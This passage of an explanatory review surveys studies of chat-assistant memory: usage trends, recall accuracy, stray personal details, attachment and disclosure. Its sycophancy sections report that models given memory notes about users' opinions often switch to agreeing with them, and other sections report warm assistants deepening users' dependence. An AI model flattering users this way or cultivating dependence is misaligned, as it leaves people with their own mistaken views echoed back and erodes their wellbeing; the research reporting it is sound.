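The design also left little room for the number of visits to vary freely. The researchers scheduled a check-in every morning and a reflection every evening, and paid participants up to $80 depending on how much they completed. The analysis of session frequency includes all 266 possible person-days (19 people over 14 days), which means everyone used PAIR every day, so the study couldn't detect whether memory would make people return on more days. The researchers acknowledge in the September paper that the schedule doesn't reflect voluntary use. Participants started 55% of the sessions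 themselves, to record events as they happened, but the reported trend combines these with the scheduled ones.

Opening messages became 3.4% shorter each day, which compounds to about 36% over the fortnight. The interviews suggest reasons other than users no longer having to explain the background, though that would also shorten openings. One participant learned to use as few words as possible, another kept openings short and waited for the agent's questions, and a third shared less after getting repetitive advice. The number of turns per conversation didn't reliably fall, and it could hardly have done so, because the researchers had designed PAIR to aim for about ten.

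Twelve of the 19 participants said that PAIR had forgotten something, and one had to "list it all over again" after explaining it that morning. The summary changed only after the evening session, so a conversation from the morning would not yet have been in it. In one case, PAIR's memory also reopened a closed matter by mistake, when PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current even after the participant had corrected it.

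Helpfulness ratings rose slightly, by about 0.03 points a day on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.94 in the first week and 5.14 in the second. Quan and colleagues had no group that used PAIR without memory, so they can't say whether memory caused the rise. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent had improved or she had become better at talking to it.

Participants stopped using PAIR because the study period ended, not because they decided to stop. One woman said that on day 15 she had missed talking to it. Each session had a built-in limit and she could finish it in minutes, but she still wanted the next one.

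### Usage by sign-up date

OpenAI's own data cover far more people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) grouped users of ChatGPT's consumer plans into cohorts by when they signed up, so that new users wouldn't hide what existing ones did. They divided each cohort's daily messages by its number of weekly active users. Earlier cohorts sent more messages per active user than later ones, and the figure grew over time within every cohort.

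Newer data point in the same direction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracks a 0.1% sample of users who created accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, through the end of May. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Only accounts created in the first weeks of the sample had reached six months by then. The count of task types is cumulative, so it can't fall even if a user drops all but one of them.

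The total number of messages from ChatGPT's earliest users fell somewhat during 2023 and began to grow again in late 2024, shortly after OpenAI had made saved memories available to free users. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth within cohorts to improvements in the models and to users gradually discovering new uses for what the models could already do, and they don't name memory as a cause.

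The 2026 figures can't isolate the effect of memory either. ChatGPT had some form of memory on both free and paid plans before any of the sampled accounts existed, so the sample contains no period without it. The models also changed during the sampled period.

Some of the growth may also come from lighter users quitting. If a cohort has two people, one sending two messages a day and the other ten, the average is six. When the lighter user quits, the average per active user rises to ten, even though the remaining user sends no more than before. The figures from Chatterji and colleagues could include this effect because they divide by active users. OpenAI excludes people who sent nothing in the first 28 days but doesn't state how it counts those who quit later.

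A 50% increase in messages could come from longer sessions, more sessions or both, and the argument about memory leads to different predictions for session length and number of sessions. The pensioner with her ten one-minute questions might send fewer messages than before while opening the app five times as often.

Usage may also affect memory. The more someone uses an assistant, the more information it can store, so heavy users would have fuller memories even if memory didn't affect how often they came back. Comparing them with people who turn memory off wouldn't settle the question, because someone who expects to use ChatGPT only occasionally has less reason to leave memory on.

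## What do users gain from being remembered, and when does it make answers worse?

With memory, the woman with the complicated pension no longer spends five minutes explaining it. The answers she gets may also improve, since she could easily leave out a detail when retyping everything in a hurry. But she won't necessarily be more satisfied. In two of the largest field studies of memory, it changed the conversations, or what the assistant could recall, but not users' ratings.

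### Check-in calls to people who live alone

An early field test involved CareCall, a telephone service in South Korea. Once a week, a chatbot calls middle-aged and older people who live alone and talks briefly about their health and daily life. Local officials monitor the recordings and get in touch if someone reports, for instance, skipping meals. CareCall gained a memory in September 2022. After each call, a language model summarises what the person said about health, meals, sleep, pets and places they visit, and the chatbot receives these notes for the next call.

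Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people who had the version with memory and 81 who had the one without. They analysed 1,252 calls in total, all from each person's first ten weeks.

| What the person did | Calls with memory | Calls without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gave details of a health problem | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Gave details of medical care | 31.8% | 13.5% |
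| Gave details of physical activity | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Expressed appreciation | 87.7% | 49.9% |

Without memory, the chatbot could only ask general questions. One man said in his first call that he had chronic leg pain after back surgery, but in later calls the chatbot still asked whether he had discomfort anywhere, and he kept giving much the same short answer. With memory, the chatbot asked about the specific complaint, and people tended to explain how they were treating it. They talked less about exercise, probably because each call had a limit of 15 exchanges and health took up more of them.

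Specific questions may help people who find it hard to explain themselves. One woman said in her first call that she had pain all over and found it hard to describe. In the third, the chatbot asked about her insomnia, and she said she had had it for about 15 years and her medication no longer worked. In later calls she also described asthma, heart disease and a knee replacement she needed but couldn't afford. This is a single case, but asking about her knee would probably get more out of her than asking how she was.

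The comparison probably overstates the effect of memory. Jo and colleagues excluded 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never referred to an earlier call with them, but had no equivalent reason to exclude anyone from the other group. People who say little about their health give the chatbot little to refer to, so this may have removed some of the quietest people from the memory group only. The groups also came from different districts and seasons, and the developers had trained the memory version on extra example conversations. The direction of the result is believable, but the true difference may be much smaller than 59% against 27%.

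A later, larger American study, *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,415 calls between an AI phone agent and 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. Most of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent. Each remembered item the agent mentioned was associated with a call 2.47 minutes longer, but patients didn't rate those calls any higher.

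The researchers interpret the extra minutes as engagement, but a longer call also gives the agent more time to mention things, which may explain the mentions. Among calls that ran to the end, the difference was only 0.54 minutes per item, as one would expect if patients hung up early in many of the calls without any mentions. A patient who wanted a quick answer gains nothing from a longer call. The agent used memory in only 250 calls, so the study could have missed a modest effect on satisfaction.

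Neither study measured anyone's health. In CareCall, more detail could help because an official might act on it, but a general-purpose assistant usually has no official to do so. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on AI support for mental health, cites research by Zaman and Hoque in which a chatbot's memory built up context for useful health advice, particularly for women in places with weak health systems and long waits. It also notes that few studies of AI and mental health follow up with participants, and that in those that did, early improvements shrank or disappeared.

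### Four months with a diary that remembers

CareCall compared some memory with none, while *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested whether more memory is better. For four months, 40 people talked to "Luke", an AI diary companion, and rated each session from 1 to 7. At the start of each session, the software picked one of seven memory settings at random. The smallest gave the model only a summary of up to 150 words of earlier conversations. The others added passages from those conversations, and the largest added all of them.

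The larger settings greatly improved recall but hardly changed satisfaction. On standard tests that ask a model factual questions about earlier conversations, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with everything. The satisfaction results cover 1,270 sessions from 29 people, after the researchers excluded those who gave nearly every session the same rating or pasted in text. Every setting's average rating was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary's, measured by the variation in a person's own ratings.

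Every setting included the summary, so the result doesn't show whether some memory is better than none. (The helpfulness ratings for PAIR rose slightly over two weeks, but that study had no group without memory either.) The result does suggest that a short summary gives diary users most of the satisfaction they will get from memory. One reason is that the details rarely come up. The researchers found clear references to earlier conversations, by either side, in only about 3.5% of sessions, though the true share is probably higher because they looked for explicit phrases such as "as I mentioned before".

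Memory seemed to matter more when users brought up something from before, which happened in 48 of the rated sessions. The 11 sessions in which Luke's reply showed that it had picked up the reference scored about 0.56 standard deviations higher than the other 37. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few sessions. One method of calculating the margin of error excludes zero and another doesn't, and Sumida and colleagues call the evidence moderate.

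Luke often failed to use information it had. One user planned to relax with music that Luke had recommended, and Luke replied with a pleasant remark about unwinding but didn't name any of the music. When the researchers gave the same model the same record and asked which artists it had recommended, it listed them correctly. With the full record, the model answered 78.8% of such questions, but only 7.9% of those facts appeared in its ordinary replies. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. GPT-5.5 picked up the user's reference about half the time, and a larger memory didn't improve that rate.

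In the diary study, long replies generally got higher ratings, but this link was weaker when users returned to earlier topics. Replies with more specific names seemed to make up for this, although how strongly depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They conclude that users are less satisfied when they return to a topic and get a long, generic reply that ignores it. This fits the music example, but the researchers used rough measures, such as overlapping words and capitalised names, and didn't check whether each long reply had ignored the topic.

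The study also offers some evidence that people dislike repeating themselves. In sessions that returned to earlier topics, users who wrote more gave lower ratings, perhaps because they were telling Luke things it should already have known. They may also have written more because they were having a bad day.

Luke sometimes raised old topics itself, and users took up only 19 of the 64 it raised. In eight rated sessions it did so at a clearly bad moment, such as when the user had just started something else or was signing off. Ratings in those sessions were about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight sessions are too few to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think that an assistant should mention what it knows whenever it can.

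### Preferences and long projects

Memory can also help an assistant follow a user's preferences. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that develops memory for companion apps, compared models given the full text of a long exchange with models given organised notes drawn from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the user's preferences about content in 63.4% of cases with the notes and 49.2% with the full text. For preferences about style, the figures were 66.3% and 51.2%. Two other models, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, did no better or slightly worse with the notes. Across four models, the notes raised the replies' scores for emotional intelligence, as rated by another model, by 11.4%. No users took part in the study. Because both versions had access to the same conversation, it measures the value of organising memory rather than of having it.

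For work that lasts weeks, the case for memory rests mostly on reasoning and examples. One user planned a trip to Vienna with the help of Luke, the diary companion, followed the plan, and later told Luke that going on a weekday had avoided the crowds. Luke's reply mentioned the schnitzel restaurant by name. A student whose assistant keeps a list of last week's algebra mistakes can start with those instead of reviewing the whole chapter. But none of these studies measured whether people whose assistants have memory finish projects sooner or learn more.

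### Old facts and stray details

Some stored facts are out of date, like the record of the wet phone. After each call, Hippocratic AI's software updates old notes and deletes any that the new conversation contradicts, but this works only if the patient mentions the change.

Some accurate facts are also not worth mentioning. CareCall kept asking an 86-year-old woman about her back pain, and each time she answered that she was too old to get better. It asked a person who had lost most of their teeth how the teeth were, as if they might recover. One man told Jo and colleagues that he saw no point in bringing up old people's ailments at all. Memory led another man to disclose less, because he found questions about his blood pressure medication too personal and avoided them by saying that he was doing all right.

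*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes four ways to handle a stored fact: ignore it, limit its influence, update it or use it. The right choice depends on the question. A note that a user is vegetarian should affect a recipe but not an explanation of mortgages.

Models often use stored notes about a user where they don't belong, as when ChatGPT added Half Moon Bay to Willison's picture of a dog. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 requests, each accompanied by irrelevant notes about the user. The median model failed on 53% of the requests. In some of the worst failures, details of a person's education or early life appeared in answers about health.

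Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, kept the most effective ones, and had people check that they were realistic. That figure therefore doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies contain stray personal details, though the test does show that the weakness is widespread. It also included 100 requests for which the notes were useful. GPT-5.2 was best at leaving out irrelevant notes, and Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant ones. Across all the models, the two abilities were only weakly related.

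### More agreement with the user

A more serious problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Models do this without memory too, but notes about a person give them more to agree with.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from them.

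| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

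Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in less than a third of cases without a memory profile and in about three quarters with one. The full conversations contained more about each student but had a much smaller effect on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. If so, the problem is partly how a product tells the model to use its notes. A language model judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

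GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, didn't become more agreeable, but later work gives less reason to think the problem is going away. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with three commercial memory systems. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, let the memory system take notes, and then asked the model a question for which that belief suggested the wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's answer.

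The effect was small on questions about science and medicine. GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases when it had the full conversation and in 2.6% to 3.7% when it had only the notes. The effect was larger on moral questions, which were chosen because most people agree on the answer. With a memory system called Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. With another memory system, Zep, GPT-5.2's rate rose only to 18.1%.

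The two studies' findings on OpenAI's newer models can both be correct. The students' profiles described them in general and didn't include their opinions on the conflicts in the test, while the notes in the later experiment contained the user's mistaken view on the question being tested. A model may be able to avoid flattering a user when it has only a general profile, but still give way when its notes include the user's opinion on the question.

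Much of the difference between notes and full conversations comes from how the systems take notes. A note that records what the user said but omits the assistant's objection makes a disputed claim look like a plain fact about the user. When the simulated assistant had argued back, the rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it barely changed. When the user had accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also reduced the problem by including the assistant's side in the notes, or by storing a summary of the whole exchange. Neither change made the system worse at recalling facts.

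Stored beliefs can also help. When the user's view was correct, the notes led models that had been wrong to switch to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. This helps users who know the subject, but someone who asks for a second opinion may get their own opinion back. *PersistBench* also paired 200 questions that call for an objective answer with notes about the user's beliefs or identity. The median model failed on 97% of these questions, though the researchers had again selected them to provoke failures.

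### How much memory each benefit needs

To save users from repeating themselves and to carry work forward, an assistant mostly needs facts about the task. For a tax return, these are the user's sources of income and last year's figures. For a dissertation, they might be the outline, the supervisor's comments and a list of remaining tasks. The assistant doesn't need to know that the student is afraid of failure or has quarrelled with a flatmate. The user can keep the facts about the task in a document, or in a memory limited to one project, and delete them when the work is finished.

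An assistant often needs to know a few lasting facts about a person, such as an allergy, a regular medication or a small budget, to give advice that suits their situation. These facts can matter a great deal, but they fit in a short list that the user can write and check.

An assistant needs a lasting picture of the person when its value lies in noticing patterns or in making the person feel known. It can't point out that someone has slept badly for three months if it has only last night's conversation. Similarly, a tutor needs to remember a student's work in several subjects to see that the student makes the same kind of mistake in all of them. Even then, the picture can be narrow. CareCall followed people's health with notes on five topics, and the diary users were about as satisfied with a 150-word summary as with a record of everything they had said.

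What the notes contain also matters. A note of what the user thinks about a moral question can change the model's answer, while a list of medications gives it little opportunity to flatter the user. Someone who wants an honest view of a quarrel with their brother may do better in a temporary chat, even if they have to repeat background that the model would otherwise have in its notes.

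## Does being remembered make people more attached?

CareCall's users gave more details about their health when the chatbot remembered what they had already told it. Sharing more is one of the main ways relationships between people deepen. Social Penetration Theory, which the psychologists Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, describes how people begin with safe subjects and share more private ones as trust grows. If people relate to chat assistants in a similar way, an assistant that brings up something from last week could lead the user to tell it more and, over some months, to become attached enough to miss it.

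Two large randomised trials compared assistants with and without memory, and neither found that memory made people feel much closer to the assistant. Smaller studies suggest that people who feel remembered also tend to open up more, but feeling remembered seems to depend on more than what the assistant has stored.

### Warmth, topic and memory over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. For four weeks, the participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers varied three things at random:

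- **Relationship-seeking behaviour:** the assistant was warm or cold to one of five degrees. The warmest versions joked, showed simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own and took a personal interest in the user. The coldest were formal and impersonal.
- **Topic:** half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy.
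- **Memory:** half had an assistant that received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For the other half, it started from nothing each day.

The researchers controlled the warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They computed the vector *v* from pairs of warm and cold replies to the same messages, so that adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. During the trial they added λ*v* at one stage of the model's processing, with λ running from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (warmest). A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to ignore it. When simulated users asked the steered model for a different manner, its behaviour barely changed.

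Participants noticed the memory. On average, they rated how much the AI seemed to remember their conversations at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory changed little else. The table shows differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, except for health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires.

| Outcome | Warm assistant compared with cold | Memory compared with none |
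|---|---|---|
| How likeable the assistant was | +5.4 | no significant effect |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | no significant effect |
| How helpful it was | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI assistants seemed | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional and social health | no significant effect | no significant effect |

To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a measure they call separation distress. They also asked how well the AI seemed to understand them, how much they relied on it between sessions, and how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts. Compared with cold assistants, warm ones raised separation distress by 6.0 points, feeling understood by 10.3, reliance by 2.7 and comfort with sharing by 2.5. Discussing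 personal topics rather than debating policy raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with sharing by 6.7.

The researchers report that memory improved some measures of the relationship but mostly had no effect. They suggest that warm assistants may have created an illusion of memory. Among people whose assistant stored nothing, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. Such an illusion would make the groups with and without memory more alike, but it can't fully explain why memory mostly had no effect, because the groups still differed by 50 points in how much the AI seemed to remember.

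The comparison of warm with cold assistants also overstates how much warmth matters in most people's lives, since few users choose between a chatty companion and a deliberately stiff one. Still, commercial models have been getting warmer. The researchers gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the trial's assistant at λ = 0.28. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the maximum, where some users seem to have found the warmth excessive. By 2025, ordinary assistants, with or without memory, had moved towards the level of warmth at which people in the trial grew most attached.

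Whether the effect of memory differs between personal and political conversations remains largely unexamined. The researchers' main statistical model allowed the effect to vary with the assistant's warmth and over time, but not with the type of conversation. A user may care little that an assistant remembers their views on rail fares but a great deal that it remembers their divorce. Averaging across both types of conversation could hide such a difference, which matters for proposals to cap memory in emotional chats.

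The two effects memory did have were small, and on average participants still saw the AI as more tool than friend. But even a small change in how people see an assistant could have consequences. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting had no significant overall effect on social health, but people in the chatbot group who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers couldn't assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so we can't tell whether that perception caused the effects. If it did, memory might influence people's relationships a little by making the assistant seem more humanlike.

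### Liking and wanting

The trial's most worrying result concerns the distinction addiction researchers draw between "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue. People usually want more of what they enjoy, but a gambler can get less and less fun from a slot machine and still find it hard to walk past one.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by how likeable and engaging people found the assistant. They measured wanting with the weekly question about sadness. Warm assistants were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. People had tired of the warm ones a little and come to like the cold ones more. But separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. The feeling of being understood fell by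 1.7 points a week.

At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to their AI or finish the study immediately. Their pay was fixed, so they weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. About 44% chose to say goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among the rest, so the sadness people reported in the questionnaire does seem to be related to how they act. People who had used a warm assistant also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

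The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. This timing suggests that some of it was ordinary sadness about something ending. People can feel the same way when a holiday or an evening class ends, even if they manage fine without it. Showing that people had become dependent would require other evidence.

The researchers also fitted separate trends to each participant's liking and wanting of the AI, then grouped participants by whether each trend rose or fell. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more over time but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

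The 23.0% includes anyone whose enjoyment fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly, so it doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent. Across all groups, wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together in this sample.

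The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who used a warm assistant than among those who used a cold one (one extra person in every 23). It was about nine points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm assistant than among those who debated policy with a cold one (one in every 11). Kirk and colleagues tested whether warmth and topic affected the pattern, but not whether memory did, so the 23.0% does not support the idea that being remembered makes people want an assistant they no longer enjoy.

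### Five days of relationship advice

The other trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), focused on memory. It studied 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as how the person gives and receives affection or where they draw boundaries with someone who drains their energy. All the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

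All participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. The first received summaries of the person's earlier sessions. The second received a profile based on the questionnaire, similar to custom instructions written by the user. The third, the control, had no personal information.

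Closeness grew with every session at similar rates in all three groups, so talking to the assistant every day had more effect than being remembered by it. Average closeness over the study was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with neither. Participants also found the assistant more competent and more useful over time, whether or not it had information about them.

These results rule out a large effect of memory but not a modest one. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session in the control group, and memory added an estimated 0.03 points to that, with a margin of error of about 0.06. With memory, closeness could therefore have grown anywhere from about 20% slower to about 60% faster.

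Participants whose assistant had memory didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. But the researchers also counted the opinions, experiences, feelings and facts that people revealed, and this count rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. Averaged over the whole study, the counts were 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. People may have been telling the assistant more without noticing.

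To test reliance, the researchers asked participants on the last day to list plausible new uses for a household item and led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on it. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had used the assistant with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. They accepted about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones on average, which could be a sign of growing trust, though accepting a good suggestion isn't a mistake. This result and the faster rise in counted disclosures both come from exploratory analyses. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance and didn't correct for the number of tests they ran, so one or both results may be due to chance.

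Memory made no significant difference to how much people regretted what they had shared. It also left them no more comfortable than the control group about asking a chatbot for advice. On a few questions, it seemed to make people more reserved. After the study, participants whose chatbot had memory were less willing than the control group to agree that seeking advice or care from a chatbot is acceptable. These analyses were also exploratory.

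After the first session, people in the memory group said they were less likely to follow the assistant's advice than people in the control group. Memory can't explain this difference, because the assistant had nothing to remember yet. It differed from the control only in its instructions on how to personalise replies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know the user too early may feel presumptuous, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions are a possible cause. Jain and colleagues suspected the same kind of instruction in their study of flattery.

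The trial also found that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group with the questionnaire profile. The researchers suggest that an assistant that recalls past conversations resembles a human adviser, and so can replace one more easily than an assistant that relies on a questionnaire. But this doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose assistant recalled nothing. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

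### What it takes to feel remembered

Evidence for a link between memory and closeness comes from a much smaller, more detailed study. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students hold ten daily conversations of about five minutes with InteLLA, a voice assistant. (Sumida also led the four-month diary study with "Luke".) InteLLA searched its record of earlier conversations at every turn and opened each session after the first by bringing up something the student had said before.

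After each session, the students rated from 1 to 7 how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were sharing personal matters, how well it remembered and understood them, how natural the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it. The researchers then checked whether students' ratings on one question predicted their ratings on another question in the next session. They controlled for earlier ratings on that second question, the passage of time and lasting differences between students.

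When a student felt one point more remembered than usual, their comfort with sharing was 0.165 points higher in the next session. Greater comfort was associated with more enjoyment. Feeling remembered was not directly linked to later enjoyment, so any benefit seems to have come through the student opening up. In an interview, one student called InteLLA's memory a springboard for the conversation.

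Enjoyment and familiarity also predicted feeling remembered, and more strongly than the reverse. A one-point rise in enjoyment predicted a rise of 0.343 in feeling remembered at the next session, and a one-point rise in familiarity predicted a rise of 0.290. A student may hear "How did your exam go?" as genuine interest after a pleasant chat but as mechanical after a dull one. Sumida and colleagues conclude that feeling remembered is partly a judgement about the relationship and not just a report on the software. Their data also support this because InteLLA's record grew with every session, yet the students' sense of being remembered didn't increase over the ten days.

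Everyone in the study used the same assistant with the same memory. The analysis compares better and worse days with InteLLA, so something else that varied from day to day, such as the student's mood or the choice of subject, could have affected both ratings. The score for feeling remembered also averages two answers, one on whether InteLLA remembered past conversations and one on whether it understood the student. Feeling understood, rather than remembered, may have encouraged people to share.

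After InteLLA forgot the name of one student's cat and asked the same questions again, the student gave up on building a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. An assistant that had never claimed to remember such details would be unlikely to disappoint users by forgetting them. Memory may therefore raise users' expectations, so that unreliable memory leaves some of them less attached than no memory would.

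### A companion or a stranger

Some people find it easier to confide in someone who won't remember. Psychologists call this the "stranger on the train" effect, since a person may tell a fellow passenger things they would keep from a colleague. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether the effect applies to chatbots. In the study, 127 people in the United States each had two short chats with a chatbot, about a day apart. The chatbot told half of them that it was a friendly companion that would remember what they said and get to know them, and told the other half that it was a friendly stranger that would forget everything and so not judge them.

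Both chatbots asked the same questions, about hobbies and tastes on one day and about loneliness and lost relationships on the other. The order mattered. Among people who were asked about loneliness on the first day, those talking to the stranger were more comfortable, averaging 5.9 out of 7 against 5.2 for those talking to the companion. Several people with the companion found such questions intrusive so early on.

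When the chat about hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people were keener to continue with the companion. Their desire to continue averaged 5.5 for the companion and 4.4 for the stranger on the first day, and 5.2 and 4.3 on the second. Each group had about 30 people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the exact pattern may not hold up in a larger study. Overall, people's comfort, enjoyment and desire to continue did not differ between the chatbots.

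The companion and the stranger differed in more than memory. They described themselves differently, and only the companion's users could see the previous day's chat on their screens. On the first day, before there was anything to remember, people already preferred to continue with the companion. They must have been drawn by the promise of being remembered or by the friendlier role. Most products come with that promise by default, while a temporary chat is closer to the stranger.

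### Why the findings differ

The trials by Kirk and Akbulut turned memory on for some people and off for others, while the InteLLA study measured a feeling among people who all had it. Both kinds of result can be true if attachment depends on feeling understood. In Kirk's trial, memory greatly increased the impression that the AI remembered but had little effect on attachment, while warmth made people feel much better understood and sadder to stop. The InteLLA study combined being remembered and being understood into one score, so a link with feeling understood would also appear as a link with feeling remembered. Analyzing the two questions separately would test this directly.

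Memory also seems to affect what people tell an assistant more than how they feel about it. CareCall's specific questions drew out more detail, and Akbulut's participants may have revealed more each day, but people didn't have to grow fond of the system for this to happen in either study. According to Social Penetration Theory, this disclosure should lead to closeness. So far it hasn't, perhaps because the assistant doesn't share in return as a person would.

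An average can also hide large differences between people. Both trials recruited paid volunteers, most of whom were not looking for company. If memory made a lonely 2% of participants much more attached and didn't affect the rest, the average would barely change. Kirk's trial was large enough to detect a three-point difference in how friend-like the AI seemed, but an effect limited to 2% of the participants whose AI had memory would have to be enormous to move the average that far.

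Both trials also gave the assistant little to remember. Kirk's participants had twenty chats of five to ten minutes over four weeks, or 100 to 200 minutes in total, and Akbulut's talked for 75 to 100 minutes in all. The ChatGPT users whose saved notes Dash and colleagues examined had each held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The assistants in both trials worked from written summaries of the chats, had no access to the user's email or calendar, and never sent a message first. Akbulut and colleagues note that richer sources could have different effects, and that they had told their model not to guess at anything the user hadn't stated. Neither trial resembles two years of using an assistant that remembers a pregnancy, a house move and a parent's illness.

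Memory might affect attachment only after months of shared history. Or the novelty of being remembered might wear off, as the appeal of the warm assistants did, until users give it no more thought than a shop website saving their address.

### Whether people come back

These trials don't settle whether memory makes people return, because both decided in advance when people would chat. Kirk's participants had a session every weekday, could miss one a week, and earned a bonus for each week they completed. Akbulut's participants had to leave the study if they missed a day. In neither trial did the drop-out rate depend on whether the assistant had memory. This is the closest either trial comes to evidence on return visits, but it is weak because people paid for each session have a reason to turn up even if they find the assistant dull.

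The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT let people chat for longer than the required minimum, but it varied voice and topic, not memory. Guingrich and Graziano checked how much people still used Replika or the word games four weeks after the 21-day study ended, when use was no longer required. They had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and the comparison let them distinguish attraction to the chatbot from routine. A trial of memory could use the same step by leaving two versions of one assistant, with and without memory, available after the last paid session and counting how often people opened each.

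Such a count would also show when people use an assistant more without feeling closer to it, which questions about closeness miss. The woman with the complicated pension may feel nothing for her assistant and still open it far more often once it remembers her case. If researchers asked her on a Friday whether she was sad that the week's conversations had ended, she would probably say no.

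## How do people who came for tasks come to depend on an assistant?

Someone who feels nothing for an assistant and uses it only for tasks could still come to rely on it for comfort. Suppose a woman asks for help with a letter about her late husband's pension, mentions that she has put it off because it upsets her, and gets a kind and sensible reply. She only wanted a letter, but the next time she is upset in the middle of the night, the assistant may be the first thing she thinks of.

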